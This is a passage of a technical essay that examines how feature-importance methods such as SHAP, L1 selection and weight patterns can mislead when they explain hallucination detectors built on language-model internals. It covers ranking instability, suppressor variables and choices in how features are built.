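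The most direct experiment used simulated groups of five features, designed to be equally important and to have a correlation of 0.9. It measured the top feature's share of its group's total importance, which would be one fifth if the credit were even. Adding trees to a single boosted model kept raising this share. The share stayed flat when the same number of trees was divided among separately trained models and their importance scores were averaged.

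They also measured how closely feature rankings agreed between runs. Their simulated data had 50 features in ten groups of five, and they repeated each method 50 times on fresh data. They defined stability as the average rank correlation between the importance scores from pairs of runs, where 1 means the same order. When features in the same group had a correlation of 0.9, a single model with about 15,000 trees had a stability of 0.938. The usual practice of tuning 30 models and explaining the best one gave 0.958. Averaging the explanations of 30 models trained with different random seeds gave about 0.977.

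These differences look small partly because only 100 of the 1,225 feature pairs are within the same group. The order of features from different groups is mostly clear, so the overall figure stays high even if the order within every group is scrambled.

The very large model is also an imperfect comparison. It was the least stable of the four main methods even with uncorrelated features, at 0.955, and it predicted worse than the others throughout, so something besides correlation contributes to its poor result. Still, its stability fell to 0.927 at a correlation of 0.95, while the seed average's stability did not fall. This fits the hypothesis and suggests that adding trees is a poor way to stabilize a detector's explanation.

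### Why one ranking cannot suit every detector

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker and colleagues state a limit that does not depend on boosting. They consider three properties that a reader might want from a ranking:

- It is faithful to a detector if it places feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher importance in that detector.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every detector that training could produce.
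- It is complete if it places one feature above the other in every pair, without ties. (Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem uses "complete" in a different sense.)

According to the theorem, if two of the possible detectors rank features j and k in opposite orders, no ranking can be stable, complete and faithful to all the detectors.

To prove this, suppose detector f gives feature j more importance than feature k, and detector g gives k more than j. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both detectors. Placing j above k is unfaithful to g, and placing k above j is unfaithful to f, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful at once.

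The researchers checked this proof in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument. The proof assumes only that the two conflicting detectors exist. Whether that assumption holds for a particular hallucination detector depends on the data and training. The argument is simple, as the researchers acknowledge in an appendix, because a fixed ranking cannot agree with detectors that disagree with one another.

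The premise is easy to prove for features that are exactly interchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. If a detector relies more on j than on k, swapping the two features' roles gives a detector with the same expected error and the opposite ranking. If training is random and has no built-in preference between the features, each order should appear half the time, which is why the paper compares the ranking to a coin flip. Real features are rarely interchangeable, so one order may appear in 60 percent of detectors, or in 99 percent.

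A second part of the paper tries to predict how lopsided the importance scores will be, and it rests on much weaker ground. It assumes that a feature's importance is proportional to the number of splits on it, and that the first mover gets T/(2 − r²) of the T splits while a correlated partner gets (1 − r²) times as many. Dividing one by the other gives a ratio of 1/(1 − r²). Lean can confirm the algebra but not the assumptions, and the measured ratios are quite different:

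| Trees | Ratio at r = 0.3 | Ratio at r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the formula | 1.10 | 5.26 |
| Measured, depth 1 | 1.28 | 1.99 |
| Measured, depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| Measured, depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.90 |
| Measured, depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.49 |

The measurements come from 100-tree XGBoost models trained on simulated data with 30 random seeds. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula overstates the ratio by a factor of two to four. For the deepest trees, the ratio is already 2.23 at a correlation of 0.3, so most of the imbalance has little to do with correlation.

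Caraker and colleagues add a correction for how much of a feature's signal a tree can capture, which brings the formula close to the results for trees of depth 1. A single split in a bell-shaped feature captures 2/π, or about 64 percent, of its variance, and the best-fitting correction was 60 percent. Depth 3 needed a correction of 30 percent, and no value fitted depth 10. The researchers describe the formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions. The formulas' accuracy doesn't affect the theorem, which requires only that the order can reverse.

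### How often rankings change in practice

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets to find out how common reversals are. For each dataset, they trained 20 XGBoost models with different random seeds, sampling 80 percent of the rows and features for each tree. They computed global SHAP importance on a fixed set of examples and examined every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5. The flip rate in this survey is the share of models that rank a pair in the less common order. If 17 models rank j above k and 3 rank k above j, the flip rate is 15 percent.

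A dataset counted as unstable if at least one of those pairs had a flip rate above 10 percent. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68 percent) were unstable. The share was 35 percent among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 percent among those with 20 or more.

A dataset counts toward the 93 percent if it has even one unstable pair, and one with many features has many pairs that could be unstable. The figure therefore doesn't mean that most bars in those charts are unreliable. The survey also doesn't show whether the unstable pairs were near the top or among features that hardly matter.

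The researchers call 68 percent a conservative lower bound, because 20 models will often miss a borderline pair. They give the chance of catching one as 32 percent in some places and 60 percent in others because, according to their table, the first figure is for a pair with a true flip rate of 10 percent and the second is for a pair with a true rate of 15 percent. But the table also shows that a pair with a true rate of 5 percent will cross the threshold 7.5 percent of the time. A dataset with 100 such pairs would have seven or eight false alarms on average, so the survey could also overstate the problem.

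Their most detailed analysis of a single dataset uses the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which has 569 tumor samples and 30 features describing the size and shape of cell nuclei. Two of these features, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98. Of 50 XGBoost models, 24 ranked one higher and 26 ranked the other higher, a flip rate of 48 percent. Of all 435 feature pairs, 162 had flip rates above 10 percent.

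Each run in this experiment changed both the random seed and the division into training and test samples, so the SHAP values also described different patients. In a control, the researchers fixed both sets and changed only the seed, and 102 pairs were still above 10 percent. They conclude that randomness in training accounts for about 63 percent of the instability.

That figure is approximate, because the two counts seem to come from different formulas. The control had a maximum flip rate of 0.51, but the share of models in a minority can't exceed 0.50. The paper's other definition, the share of all pairs of models that disagree, can slightly exceed 0.50. It also gives higher values for lopsided splits. When 3 of 50 models disagree with the rest, the flip rate is 6 percent by the first definition and 11.5 percent by the second. By the first definition, the control would probably have had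 fewer than 102 unstable pairs.

In a test with small neural networks on the same data, retraining clearly caused more variation than noise in SHAP itself. KernelSHAP estimates its values from a random set of background examples, so its results vary even for a fixed classifier. Across 20 trained networks, 380 of the 435 feature pairs had flip rates above 10 percent. Across 20 recomputations of KernelSHAP for a single network, each with a different set of 50 background examples, 47 pairs exceeded that rate. With 200 background examples, 18 did. For worst perimeter and worst area, the flip rate was 40 percent across networks and zero across recomputations.

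Switching to another importance score does not necessarily make the ranking more stable. In one comparison on the breast cancer data, permutation importance had 396 unstable pairs and TreeSHAP had 180.

Correlated features can still have a stable ranking. In data on 32,581 loans from the Lending Club platform, a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, and two other pairs of features had correlations of 0.50 or above. The order within all three pairs was stable. Age had about three times the importance of length of credit history, so small shifts in importance between them never changed their order.

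Caraker and colleagues express this with an approximate formula:

flip rate ≈ Φ(−Δ/σ)

Here Δ is the average gap in importance between two features over many retrainings, σ is the standard deviation of that gap, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When Δ equals σ, the order reverses in about 16 percent of retrained detectors. When Δ is twice σ, it reverses in about 2 percent. Correlation between the features increases σ because a detector can shift weight from one to the other with little effect on its performance, while a real difference in importance increases Δ. A ranking is therefore unstable when features are both correlated and similarly important.

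It remains unclear how much two features' coefficients must differ to keep their ranking from flipping. The paper has two simulations in which the features have a correlation of 0.9 and coefficients that differ by 0.2, but the flip rate is 48 percent in one and zero in the other.

### When a small change alters the headline

Whether an explanation counts as stable also depends on how researchers measure stability. In the first-mover paper, Caraker and colleagues summarize work by Hwang and colleagues (2026) on explanation multiplicity, which means that one decision can have several valid SHAP explanations that differ in substance. Hwang and colleagues distinguish variation caused by training and choosing a classifier from variation caused by computing the explanation. They found that two explanations can have SHAP values of almost the same size but different top features.

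In the breast cancer data, for example, averaging over many models gives the features worst area and worst perimeter an importance of 0.201 each. A change in the third decimal place would make a negligible difference to the distance between two charts, but it would decide which feature a paper names as the second most important.

Feature rankings can be highly correlated and still differ in which feature comes first. In a test using word counts from newsgroup posts as features, the rankings from 50 XGBoost models had an average rank correlation of 0.905, but the top word was unstable for 60 percent of the posts.

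For a monitor, this matters most when someone has to explain a single alarm. Caraker and colleagues simulated a similar problem in lending, where lenders must give reasons for refusing a loan. Among 6,602 rejected applicants, 43.2 percent would have received a different main reason from at least one of 25 equally legitimate models. If the top two features behind a jailbreak alarm are close substitutes, which one ranks first may likewise depend on chance in training.

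### From tabular data to model internals

Almost all of this evidence comes from ordinary tables of medical, financial and other data, so applying it to detectors built on internals is an inference. There are good reasons to expect the same problem, though. HalluShift's layer comparisons overlap, so neighboring features partly summarize the same computation. BEACON's entropy measures also overlap, and its two highest-ranked features differed by only 0.1 percentage points of gain, which could easily reverse in another training run.

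However, if one feature dominates a detector, it could come out on top every time the detector is retrained, as the Lending Club result suggests. The only way to know is to retrain the detector and check whether the same feature ranks first.

The closest experiment in *The Attribution Impossibility* uses DistilBERT, a small language model. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned it five times to classify the sentiment of sentences and ranked the words by the attention they received. For 14.5 percent of adjacent word pairs, the five runs did not all rank the same word higher. However, this experiment retrained the language model itself, while a detector study normally keeps the monitored model fixed and changes only the detector. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often a detector's features would swap places.

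The test also works only if retraining can change the model. By default, XGBoost uses every row and every feature for each tree, which makes it deterministic. With those settings, all 50 of the researchers' models gave identical rankings, whatever the seed, so a team would learn nothing about a detector's explanation from such agreement. When the researchers fixed the seed and trained on 50 different subsets of the rows, they still found 45 unstable pairs on the breast cancer data. For a hallucination detector, the equivalent would be to draw new samples of labeled answers, preferably keeping all answers to the same question together.

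### Averaging over retrained detectors

The researchers propose a remedy called DASH, short for Diversified Aggregation of SHAP. Its simplest form is to train many detectors independently, compute global SHAP importance for each, and average the results. The detector in use stays the same. Retraining takes little compute for most detectors built on internals because the recorded features can be reused without running the monitored model again.

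Caraker and colleagues describe the full version in the first-mover paper. To make the detectors differ, the method trains 200 XGBoost models with randomly chosen settings and gives each tree only 10 to 50 percent of the features, so some trees can't use the feature that usually dominates. It then discards models that predict clearly worse than the best one, picks up to 30 that rely on different features, and averages their interventional SHAP values.

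The researchers repeated the whole procedure 50 times on the breast cancer data, keeping the data split fixed. Stability was 0.376 for the best single model, 0.862 for averaging over seeds and 0.925 for DASH. In the simulations with linear effects, seed averaging did as well as DASH, so most of the benefit seems to come from training the models independently. Hiding features from the trees is also designed to spread importance across a correlated group, so an even split in a DASH chart is partly a product of the method.

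The price of a stable ranking is ties. If two features are truly interchangeable, their average importance converges to the same value, and the ranking is no longer complete. The averages will never be exactly equal in practice, however, and for interchangeable features the larger one remains a coin flip no matter how many detectors go into it. The researcher needs a rule for declaring a tie. Caraker and colleagues divide the average gap by its standard error,

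Z = |average gap| / (σ/√M)

where M is the number of detectors, and report a tie if Z is below 1.96.

They also say that a Z above 1.96 means a flip rate of at most about 2.5 percent, but their own formula gives the flip rate of a single detector as Φ(−Z/√M). With M = 25 detectors and a Z of 1.96, that is about 35 percent. The test shows whether the average gap between two features is distinguishable from zero. A pair can pass it comfortably even though individual detectors often put the features in the opposite order, so passing doesn't show that the order in a chart based on one detector is reliable.

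Averaging can also take more detectors than expected. For worst perimeter and worst area, the flip rate between averages hardly changed at first:

| Detectors per average | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% |
| 5 | 43.8% |
| 10 | 45.2% |
| 25 | 29.8% |
| 50 | 0% |

The zero in the last row is probably an artifact. The researchers had only 50 models, so if they drew without repeats, every average of 50 used the same models and had to give the same ranking. Their formula for the required number of detectors, 2.71 × σ²/Δ², gives about 120 for this pair if the acceptable flip rate is 5 percent. The two features had average importances of 0.940 and 0.901, a difference of about 4 percent. It seems hardly worthwhile to train 120 detectors to establish which is larger, and reporting the pair as tied would be more useful.

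DASH includes a diagnostic called the Feature Stability Index. It divides the typical variation in a feature's SHAP values across detectors by the feature's average importance. On a scatter plot of importance against the index, groups of correlated features are supposed to appear where both are high.

The evidence for this use is mixed. In the simulations, the average index of the informative features rose as intended, from 0.285 when features were uncorrelated to 0.461 at a correlation of 0.95. But features with no effect on the target had an index of 0.905 even without correlation, because dividing by a very small importance makes the index large. Across all 50 features, the index had a rank correlation of about −0.99 with true importance, so it mostly repeats information already in the importance scores, although Caraker and colleagues treat this result as validation. The correlations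 between features, or the flip rates, are more direct evidence that two features are substitutes.

An average over retrained detectors describes what detectors trained on such data tend to use, which can differ from what a particular detector uses. Suppose a company has deployed the detector that returns x₁. DASH might give x₁ and x₂ equal importance, even though the deployed detector ignores x₂. If a software update corrupts the x₁ measurements, the deployed detector's own SHAP chart correctly shows that the alarms are at risk, while the average understates the danger. The average is the better choice for a paper about which internals are useful for detecting hallucinations, since it depends less on one training run.

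### The heads selected by an attention-sink detector

The detector in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* shows how a selection of features can look more definite than it is. An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention but carries little meaning, such as a punctuation mark or the start-of-text marker. For each attention head, the detector gives every token a sink score, roughly the average attention it receives from itself and the tokens after it. The detector keeps the highest scores from each head, whichever tokens they belong to, and feeds them to a logistic regression. It had the best AUROC among seven attention-based detectors in 23 of 28 combinations of monitored model and dataset.

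To learn which heads matter, the researchers refitted the regression with an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the weights to the error that training minimizes. On TruthfulQA with Llama-3.2-3B as the monitored model, only 58 of 6,720 features kept a nonzero weight. Across two models and four datasets, the number ranged from 38 to 510, or about 1 to 4 percent. The researchers conclude that the detector relies on a small subset of heads and layers, and that the internal signs of hallucination are relatively localized.

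When two features are near-duplicates, an L1 penalty can lead the detector to keep one arbitrarily, and that choice can be mistaken for a finding. Weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all have the same penalty, because their absolute values add up to 1. Small differences in the training sample then decide which feature stays. A penalty on squared weights would favor the even split, which has a penalty of 0.5, compared with 1 for the other two.

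When features are nearly copies of each other, L1 regression tends to give all the weight to one of them. Caraker and colleagues treat L1 regression as the extreme case of their theory, and claim that one feature from a correlated group gets all the weight at any correlation above zero. They did not test this claim in an experiment, and it is too strong, because two weakly correlated features that both help will usually both keep nonzero weights.

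Conditions in the attention-sink study make such substitutions likely. The TruthfulQA detector had 763 labeled answers, 200 of them correct, and almost nine times as many features as answers. With so little data, many sets of heads could probably separate the two classes about equally well. The classes were also uneven, and uneven classes made rankings less stable in a simulation by Caraker and colleagues. The number of unstable correlated pairs rose from 7 of 20 with balanced classes to all 20 with a ratio of one to five.

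The researchers compared their selection with SHAP. SHAP spread importance over more features, but its highest-ranked ones largely overlapped with those the L1 penalty had kept. This is some evidence that the leading features do not depend entirely on the choice of penalty or importance score. Both analyses used the same data, so the comparison doesn't show whether the same features would lead with a new sample of answers.

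The L1 penalty also weakens the claim of a localized signature. It removes features that add little to the ones already selected, so a short list shows that a few heads are enough for detection. Hundreds of other heads could contain the same information. Testing this would require removing the selected heads from the data and training another detector on the rest. If its AUROC were nearly as high as the original's, the signal would be widespread.

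The paper's chart of importance by layer may be more dependable than its selection of individual heads. The chart adds up the absolute weights within each layer, and the totals are largest in the middle and final layers. If retraining only swaps one head for another in the same layer, those totals should change little, although swaps between neighboring layers would alter them. The paper does not report how much either result varied. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty by five-fold cross-validation, which already trains detectors on five overlapping portions of the data. Counting how often each head kept a nonzero weight in those five detectors would have been a good first test and required little extra computation.

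## Can a feature matter to the detector without being related to what it detects?

A feature can stay near the top of the attribution chart every time researchers retrain a detector and still have no relation to hallucination. Such a feature, which statisticians call a suppressor, can help the detector by cancelling noise in another feature. For example, if you weigh a jar of honey, knowing the empty jar's weight helps you work out how much honey is inside, even if heavy jars hold no more honey than light ones.

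### A perfect detector with an unrelated feature

Suppose the label y is +1 for a hallucinated answer and −1 for a correct one, with equal chance. Noise n is independent of y and follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4. The detector receives two features:

x₁ = y + n

x₂ = n

On its own, x₁ is a mediocre signal with an AUROC of 0.76, because the noise often drowns out the label. On its own, x₂ is useless. But subtracting one from the other gives a perfect detector:

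f = x₁ − x₂ = (y + n) − n = y

Both features have a mean of zero, so each feature's interventional SHAP value is its coefficient times its value, which gives x₁ and −x₂. If an answer is hallucinated and n is 3, the features are 4 and 3. Their SHAP values are 4 and −3, which add up to the score of 1.

Global importance averages the absolute values. For a normal variable with mean 0, that average is the standard deviation times √(2/π). The standard deviation of n is 2, so:

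mean |x₂| = 2 × √(2/π) ≈ 1.60

The calculation for x₁ has an extra term because its values center on +1 or −1. Both cases give the same result:

mean |x₁| = 2 × √(2/π) × e^(−1/8) + [1 − 2Φ(−1/2)] ≈ 1.41 + 0.38 = 1.79

The bar for x₂ is therefore almost 90 percent as long as the bar for x₁, although x₂ contains no information about hallucination.

Conditional SHAP also gives x₂ credit. Among answers with an x₁ of 4, about 88 percent are hallucinated, so the expected score given x₁ alone is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. Learning that x₂ is 3 then raises the expected score to 1, a gain of 0.24. If x₂ comes first, it doesn't change the expected score. The average of 0.24 and 0 gives x₂ a credit of 0.12, and x₁ gets the other 0.88.

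| Score | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 1 | −1 |
| Mean absolute interventional SHAP | 1.79 | 1.60 |
| Mean absolute conditional SHAP | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| AUROC lost when the feature's values are shuffled | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| AUROC of the feature alone | 0.76 | 0.50 |

Only the last row compares each feature directly with the label, and only there does x₂ look irrelevant.

### Prompt length as a suppressor

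Let x₁ be an attention score that measures how widely one head spreads its attention. Suppose it is higher for hallucinated answers, but also rises with prompt length because a longer prompt has more tokens to attend to. Let x₂ be prompt length, rescaled to equal the amount that length adds to the attention score. In this dataset, long prompts lead to hallucinations no more often than short ones. The detector uses length only to subtract its effect from the attention score.

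The SHAP chart would still show prompt length as nearly as important as attention, and a plot of the signed values would show that long prompts lower the detector's score. Padding a prompt would not change even the detector's score, because it would raise x₁ and x₂ by the same amount, but a developer who saw these plots might conclude that padding prevents hallucinations.

*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives a medical example. Patients eat breakfast before a blood glucose test, and both diabetes and carbohydrates raise the reading. Conditional Shapley values for predicting diabetes are negative for carbohydrates because a large breakfast explains part of a high reading, which makes diabetes a less likely explanation. The negative values don't mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. This is collider bias, in which two unrelated causes become associated once their common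 effect is known.

In the *PHRBench* chart, total prompt length had the largest share of SHAP importance. Length may itself predict hallucination there, or it may make other features that vary with length more useful to the predictor. These two explanations cannot be distinguished from the SHAP values alone.

If long prompts happened to contain more hallucinations in the training data, length would be a shortcut, and the detector could fail in deployment on data without that association. If length is instead a suppressor, the correction still works when the share of long prompts changes, as long as length affects attention in the same way.

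### Weights and patterns

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues analyzed this problem in their 2014 paper *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Researchers often train linear classifiers on brain recordings and then use the weights to infer which regions are involved in a mental process. A surgeon who relied on misleading weights to decide where to remove tissue could harm the patient.

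Their solution separates a classifier's weights, which combine the features to recover the signal, from the signal's pattern, which is how strongly the signal appears in each feature. In the example, the weights are 1 and −1, but the pattern is 1 and 0 because y affects only x₁.

For a linear detector with weights w and output f, the pattern is

a = Cov(x, f) / Var(f) = Σw / Var(f)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. In the example, x₁ has variance 5, x₂ has variance 4, their covariance is 4, and f has variance 1. The pattern is therefore:

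- x₁: 5 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 1
- x₂: 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 0

The formula gives x₂ zero because this detector removes the noise completely. Suppose a penalty on large weights had instead produced the detector x₁ − 0.5x₂. Its AUROC would still be 0.92, but the covariances with its output would be 3 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. Because some of the noise remains in the score, the pattern would give the suppressor x₂ two-thirds as much importance as x₁, even though the covariance of x₂ with the label would still be zero.

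A pattern can also assign a high value to a feature that the detector does not use. When the detector returned x₁ and ignored a second feature that had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁, the second feature's covariance with the output was 0.9. Patterns therefore do not show which inputs a detector relies on, and they show which features are related to hallucination only if the detector's score tracks the label well.

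Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) argue in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* that using the labels would explain the task instead of the classifier. That is a good reason to avoid them when the goal is to explain the classifier. But someone who wants to know whether an attention feature is related to hallucination is asking about the task, and should use the labels.

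Brain researchers still use the 2014 method. For example, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies it to connections between brain regions and justifies it with almost the same two-feature example.

### Tests with known answers

Importance scores are hard to prove wrong on real data, because nobody knows the correct scores. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses artificial images in which the researchers controlled which pixels were related to the label.

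Each image had 8 × 8 pixels. The signal appeared in the upper-left and lower-left corners, while a strong source of noise affected the upper-left and upper-right corners. The upper-right corner therefore contained no information about the label, but a classifier could use it to remove noise from the upper left. The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained logistic regressions on them, some as single-layer neural networks.

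They then checked whether each method ranked the signal pixels above the others. When the signal was strong, the pattern method did this almost perfectly, as did FIRM, which measures how much the expected output varies with a feature, and two methods that extend patterns to neural networks. Conditional SHAP did only moderately well and assigned substantial importance to the upper-right corner. Permutation importance and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, leveled off at an AUROC of about 0.6. Permutation importance even scored the noise-only corner higher than the signal-only corner.

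A method that fails in a simulation may have failed because of its settings. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, ruled this out for a two-feature problem by deriving the scores algebraically. They allowed any correlation between the noise in the two features and used the best possible classifier. Patterns and FIRM gave the suppressor a score of exactly zero, but whenever the noise was correlated, both versions of SHAP gave it a nonzero score, as did permutation importance, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest input change that would alter the decision.

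The suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature, so keeping only the highest-ranked features does not solve the problem. The common test of removing a feature to see whether performance drops does not solve it either, because removing a suppressor does make the classifier worse, which would seem to confirm its high rank.

These results come from linear problems. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the tests to nonlinear ones, using 64 × 64 pixel images that contained T-shaped and L-shaped blocks like those in Tetris. They used one linear and three nonlinear tasks, and three backgrounds: independent noise, smoothed noise and photographs. Smoothing correlates neighboring pixels, so pixels outside a shape can help a classifier remove noise from those inside it. The researchers applied 16 attribution methods to logistic regressions and two kinds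 of neural network.

Explanations were usually worse with smoothed noise than with independent noise. On two of the nonlinear tasks with smoothed noise, a simple edge-detection filter that ignored the classifier did better than nearly every attribution method. The neural-network versions of the pattern method also performed poorly on most of the nonlinear tasks, so the success of patterns on linear problems doesn't guarantee success on nonlinear ones.

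Suppressors may not account for all of the decline. Clark and colleagues adjusted the strength of the shapes so that the classifiers reached at least 80 percent accuracy, which made the shapes fainter with smoothed noise than with independent noise in three of the four tasks. In the task with moved and rotated shapes, for example, the shape's weight in the image was 0.375 with smoothed noise and 0.575 with independent noise. Fainter shapes could be harder to locate even without suppressors.

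A later experiment suggests that, in images, something besides suppression can inflate a feature's importance. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to tell cats from dogs. In one version of the data, a watermark appeared on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats. In another, it appeared on half of each. Networks trained on the first version learned to use the watermark as a shortcut, so their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on images where it no longer indicated the animal. Networks trained on the second version scored 0.89 on both kinds of images.

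Yet five attribution methods, including a variant of SHAP, highlighted the watermark in both groups of networks, and even in networks that had never seen a watermark in training. The importance they assigned to the watermark's area depended far more on whether the test image had a watermark, which explained more than 45 percent of the variation, than on whether the watermark had indicated the animal during training, which explained at most 3 percent.

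Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly respond to visually prominent features. A table of attention scores has no visible edges, so this explanation probably doesn't apply to a small detector built on internals. Still, the importance maps barely showed that the networks had learned different things about the watermark.

None of these studies measures how often strong suppressors occur among features computed from language models. Suppressors are plausible wherever several features share a source of variation, such as length or topic. Using an L1 penalty to select a short list of features doesn't rule them out, because the penalty can keep a suppressor that improves the predictions enough. Some of the heads that the attention-sink detector selected may therefore mainly correct the scores of other heads.

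### Should a suppressor get credit?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that a feature should receive importance only if it is statistically associated with the target, a requirement they call the statistical association property. Their reason is that people use importance scores to find shortcuts, make scientific discoveries and decide what to change, and in each case assume that an important feature is related to the target.

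They give the example of a hiring model with a nonzero weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using sex to predict job performance, or it may be using it to remove sex-related differences from another feature. The weight looks the same in both cases, but an auditor would judge the two uses very differently.

They also question whether the perfect detector "uses" x₂ at all, since its output is independent of x₂. The answer depends on what one changes. Lengthening the actual prompt changes both features and does not affect the score, but changing only the recorded length changes the score one for one.

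The opposing view is based on that second kind of change. Chen, Janizek and colleagues did not discuss suppressors, but an explanation that is "true to the model" in their sense should assign x₂ its value of 1.60. If a software fault set every recorded length to zero, the detector's AUROC would fall from 1.00 to 0.76. An engineer who saw a pattern of 1 and 0 might delete the length feature as useless and cause the same loss.

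Both positions are right, but about different claims. The suppressor should get credit when the claim is that the detector relies on prompt length, but not when it is that prompt length is related to hallucination. Neither kind of score supports the claim that a component of the monitored model produces hallucinations. Haufe and colleagues themselves describe association as necessary but not sufficient.

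The two sides agree on more than their dispute suggests. Wilming and colleagues define one set of features that influence a model's decision and another of features related to the target. In their two-feature example, the suppressor belongs only to the first set. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs to know which inputs the model uses.

The association requirement also has a problem, because some features are informative only in combination. Suppose two independent features are each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the label is their product. Neither feature alone predicts the label, but together they determine it. In a hallucination detector, widely spread attention might indicate hallucination when the prompt includes a source passage and a correct answer when it does not. Testing one feature at a time would then rule out both attention and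 the presence of a passage. Martin and Haufe use a product like this to show that such tests are not enough, although the features in their printed version are 0 or 1, so each one alone does predict the label.

One of the *XAI-TRIS* tasks has the same structure. The label depends on whether the T and the L are both brighter or both darker than the background, or one is brighter and the other darker. No single pixel predicts the label, but the benchmark rightly counts the pixels in both shapes as important.

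Some recent methods are designed to credit features that matter in combination without crediting suppressors. Gjølbye and colleagues approximate a nonlinear classifier with a linear one around a single input, then compute a pattern from nearby data. They tested this on a label that depends on whether two hidden signals have the same sign. Two features each contained one signal mixed with shared noise, and a third, the suppressor, contained only the noise. LIME and KernelSHAP gave the suppressor substantial credit, while the new method gave it almost none. But the first two features are also unrelated to the label when taken one at a time, so requiring each feature to be associated with the label cannot explain why they deserve credit and the suppressor does not.

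Martin and Haufe address this by adding causal information to Shapley values. Their version measures how a feature relates to the label when someone sets the other features to chosen values instead of observing them. In the breakfast example, setting the glucose reading by hand breaks its link to both carbohydrates and diabetes, so carbohydrates get a score of zero. For a hallucination detector, their scores would describe how features relate to hallucination, not to the detector's output.

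The method requires a causal graph of the features and the label. For a detector built on internals, part of that graph is easy to draw, since prompt length can affect attention but attention cannot affect the length of a prompt already written. But researchers usually do not know whether a particular attention head contributes to a false answer or merely responds to the same difficult question, and this is often what they hoped to learn from the importance scores.

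## How does the way features are built change the explanation?

An attribution method can only divide credit among the features it is given. Before it runs, researchers have chosen which layers and tokens to record, how to combine the numbers and which features to keep. Two teams could record the same internals from the same monitored model and train equally accurate detectors, yet publish different attribution charts because they defined their features differently.

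### Combining many numbers into one

A hand-crafted feature usually reduces many numbers to one, and the formula determines what information is lost. Suppose a language model makes up a date in a 20-token answer. The top token's probability is 0.10 at the date and 0.95 everywhere else, so the average is 0.91. In another answer, the probability is 0.90 at every token. The answer with the invented date looks slightly more confident if the feature is the average, but far less confident if it is the minimum (0.10 against 0.90). An attribution chart could therefore show a short bar for token probability when the detector uses the average and a long one when it uses the minimum.

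The minimum tends to fall as answers get longer, which is a different weakness. If each token independently has a 5 percent chance of a top probability below 0.2, about 40 percent of ten-token answers and 92 percent of fifty-token answers will contain at least one such token. A detector might then use the minimum partly as a measure of length.

Normalization raises a similar problem. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens has an entropy of 4.6 (using natural logarithms), and one that does so over 1,000 tokens has an entropy of 6.9. Dividing each by the highest possible entropy for its length gives 1 in both cases. Raw entropy depends on both how evenly the head spreads its attention and how long the text is, and a bar labeled "attention entropy" doesn't show which of the two the detector uses.

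### Splitting a signal and dropping the copies

Researchers also choose how many features represent each signal. Suppose a detector adds attention entropy, with a weight of 1, to an independent measure of token probability, with a weight of 0.5. Both follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now replace the single entropy feature with the entropies of five neighboring layers, which are almost identical, and let the detector give each a weight of 0.2. Its output hardly changes, but the SHAP chart does:

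| Features for attention entropy | Mean absolute SHAP, entropy | Mean absolute SHAP, token probability | Top bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.80 | 0.40 | Entropy |
| Five near-copies | 0.16 each, 0.80 in total | 0.40 | Token probability |
| One, after dropping the other four | 0.80 | 0.40 | Entropy |

When entropy is included as five copies, it falls from first place and the copies rank second through sixth, although the detector relies on entropy as much as before. These are interventional values, and they would be less equal across the copies if the detector had put most of its weight on one of them.

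Adding up the bars recovers the group's importance here only because all five weights are positive. If a detector gives two copies weights of 1.5 and −0.5, together they have the same effect as one copy with a weight of 1, but their bars of 1.20 and 0.40 add up to twice the correct figure. It is safer to add the signed SHAP values within the group for each example, then average the absolute totals.

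Many researchers drop correlated features before training, which makes the chart easier to read. Pruning took one hallucination detector, InterpDetect, from 476 features to 341. But each remaining feature then gets credit that could have gone to the correlated features that were dropped. If a team keeps only the entropy of layer 14, its chart will show a long bar for layer 14, and readers may conclude that something special happens there. Keeping layer 18 instead would have produced an equally good detector, with the long bar for layer 18.

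As with an L1 penalty, the choice of which correlated feature to keep is often arbitrary. A common rule goes through the features in order and drops any that correlates too strongly with one already kept. If the columns are in layer order, the rule keeps the earliest layer of every correlated group, so the chart will overrepresent early layers because of the column order rather than anything in the monitored model.

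### What happened when researchers recoded age and race

The best direct evidence on recoding comes from census data. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) trained XGBoost classifiers on two sets of 2018 records from Virginia. The first set covers 46,144 people and has eight features for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. The second covers 25,524 people and has 16 features for predicting whether a person has public health insurance.

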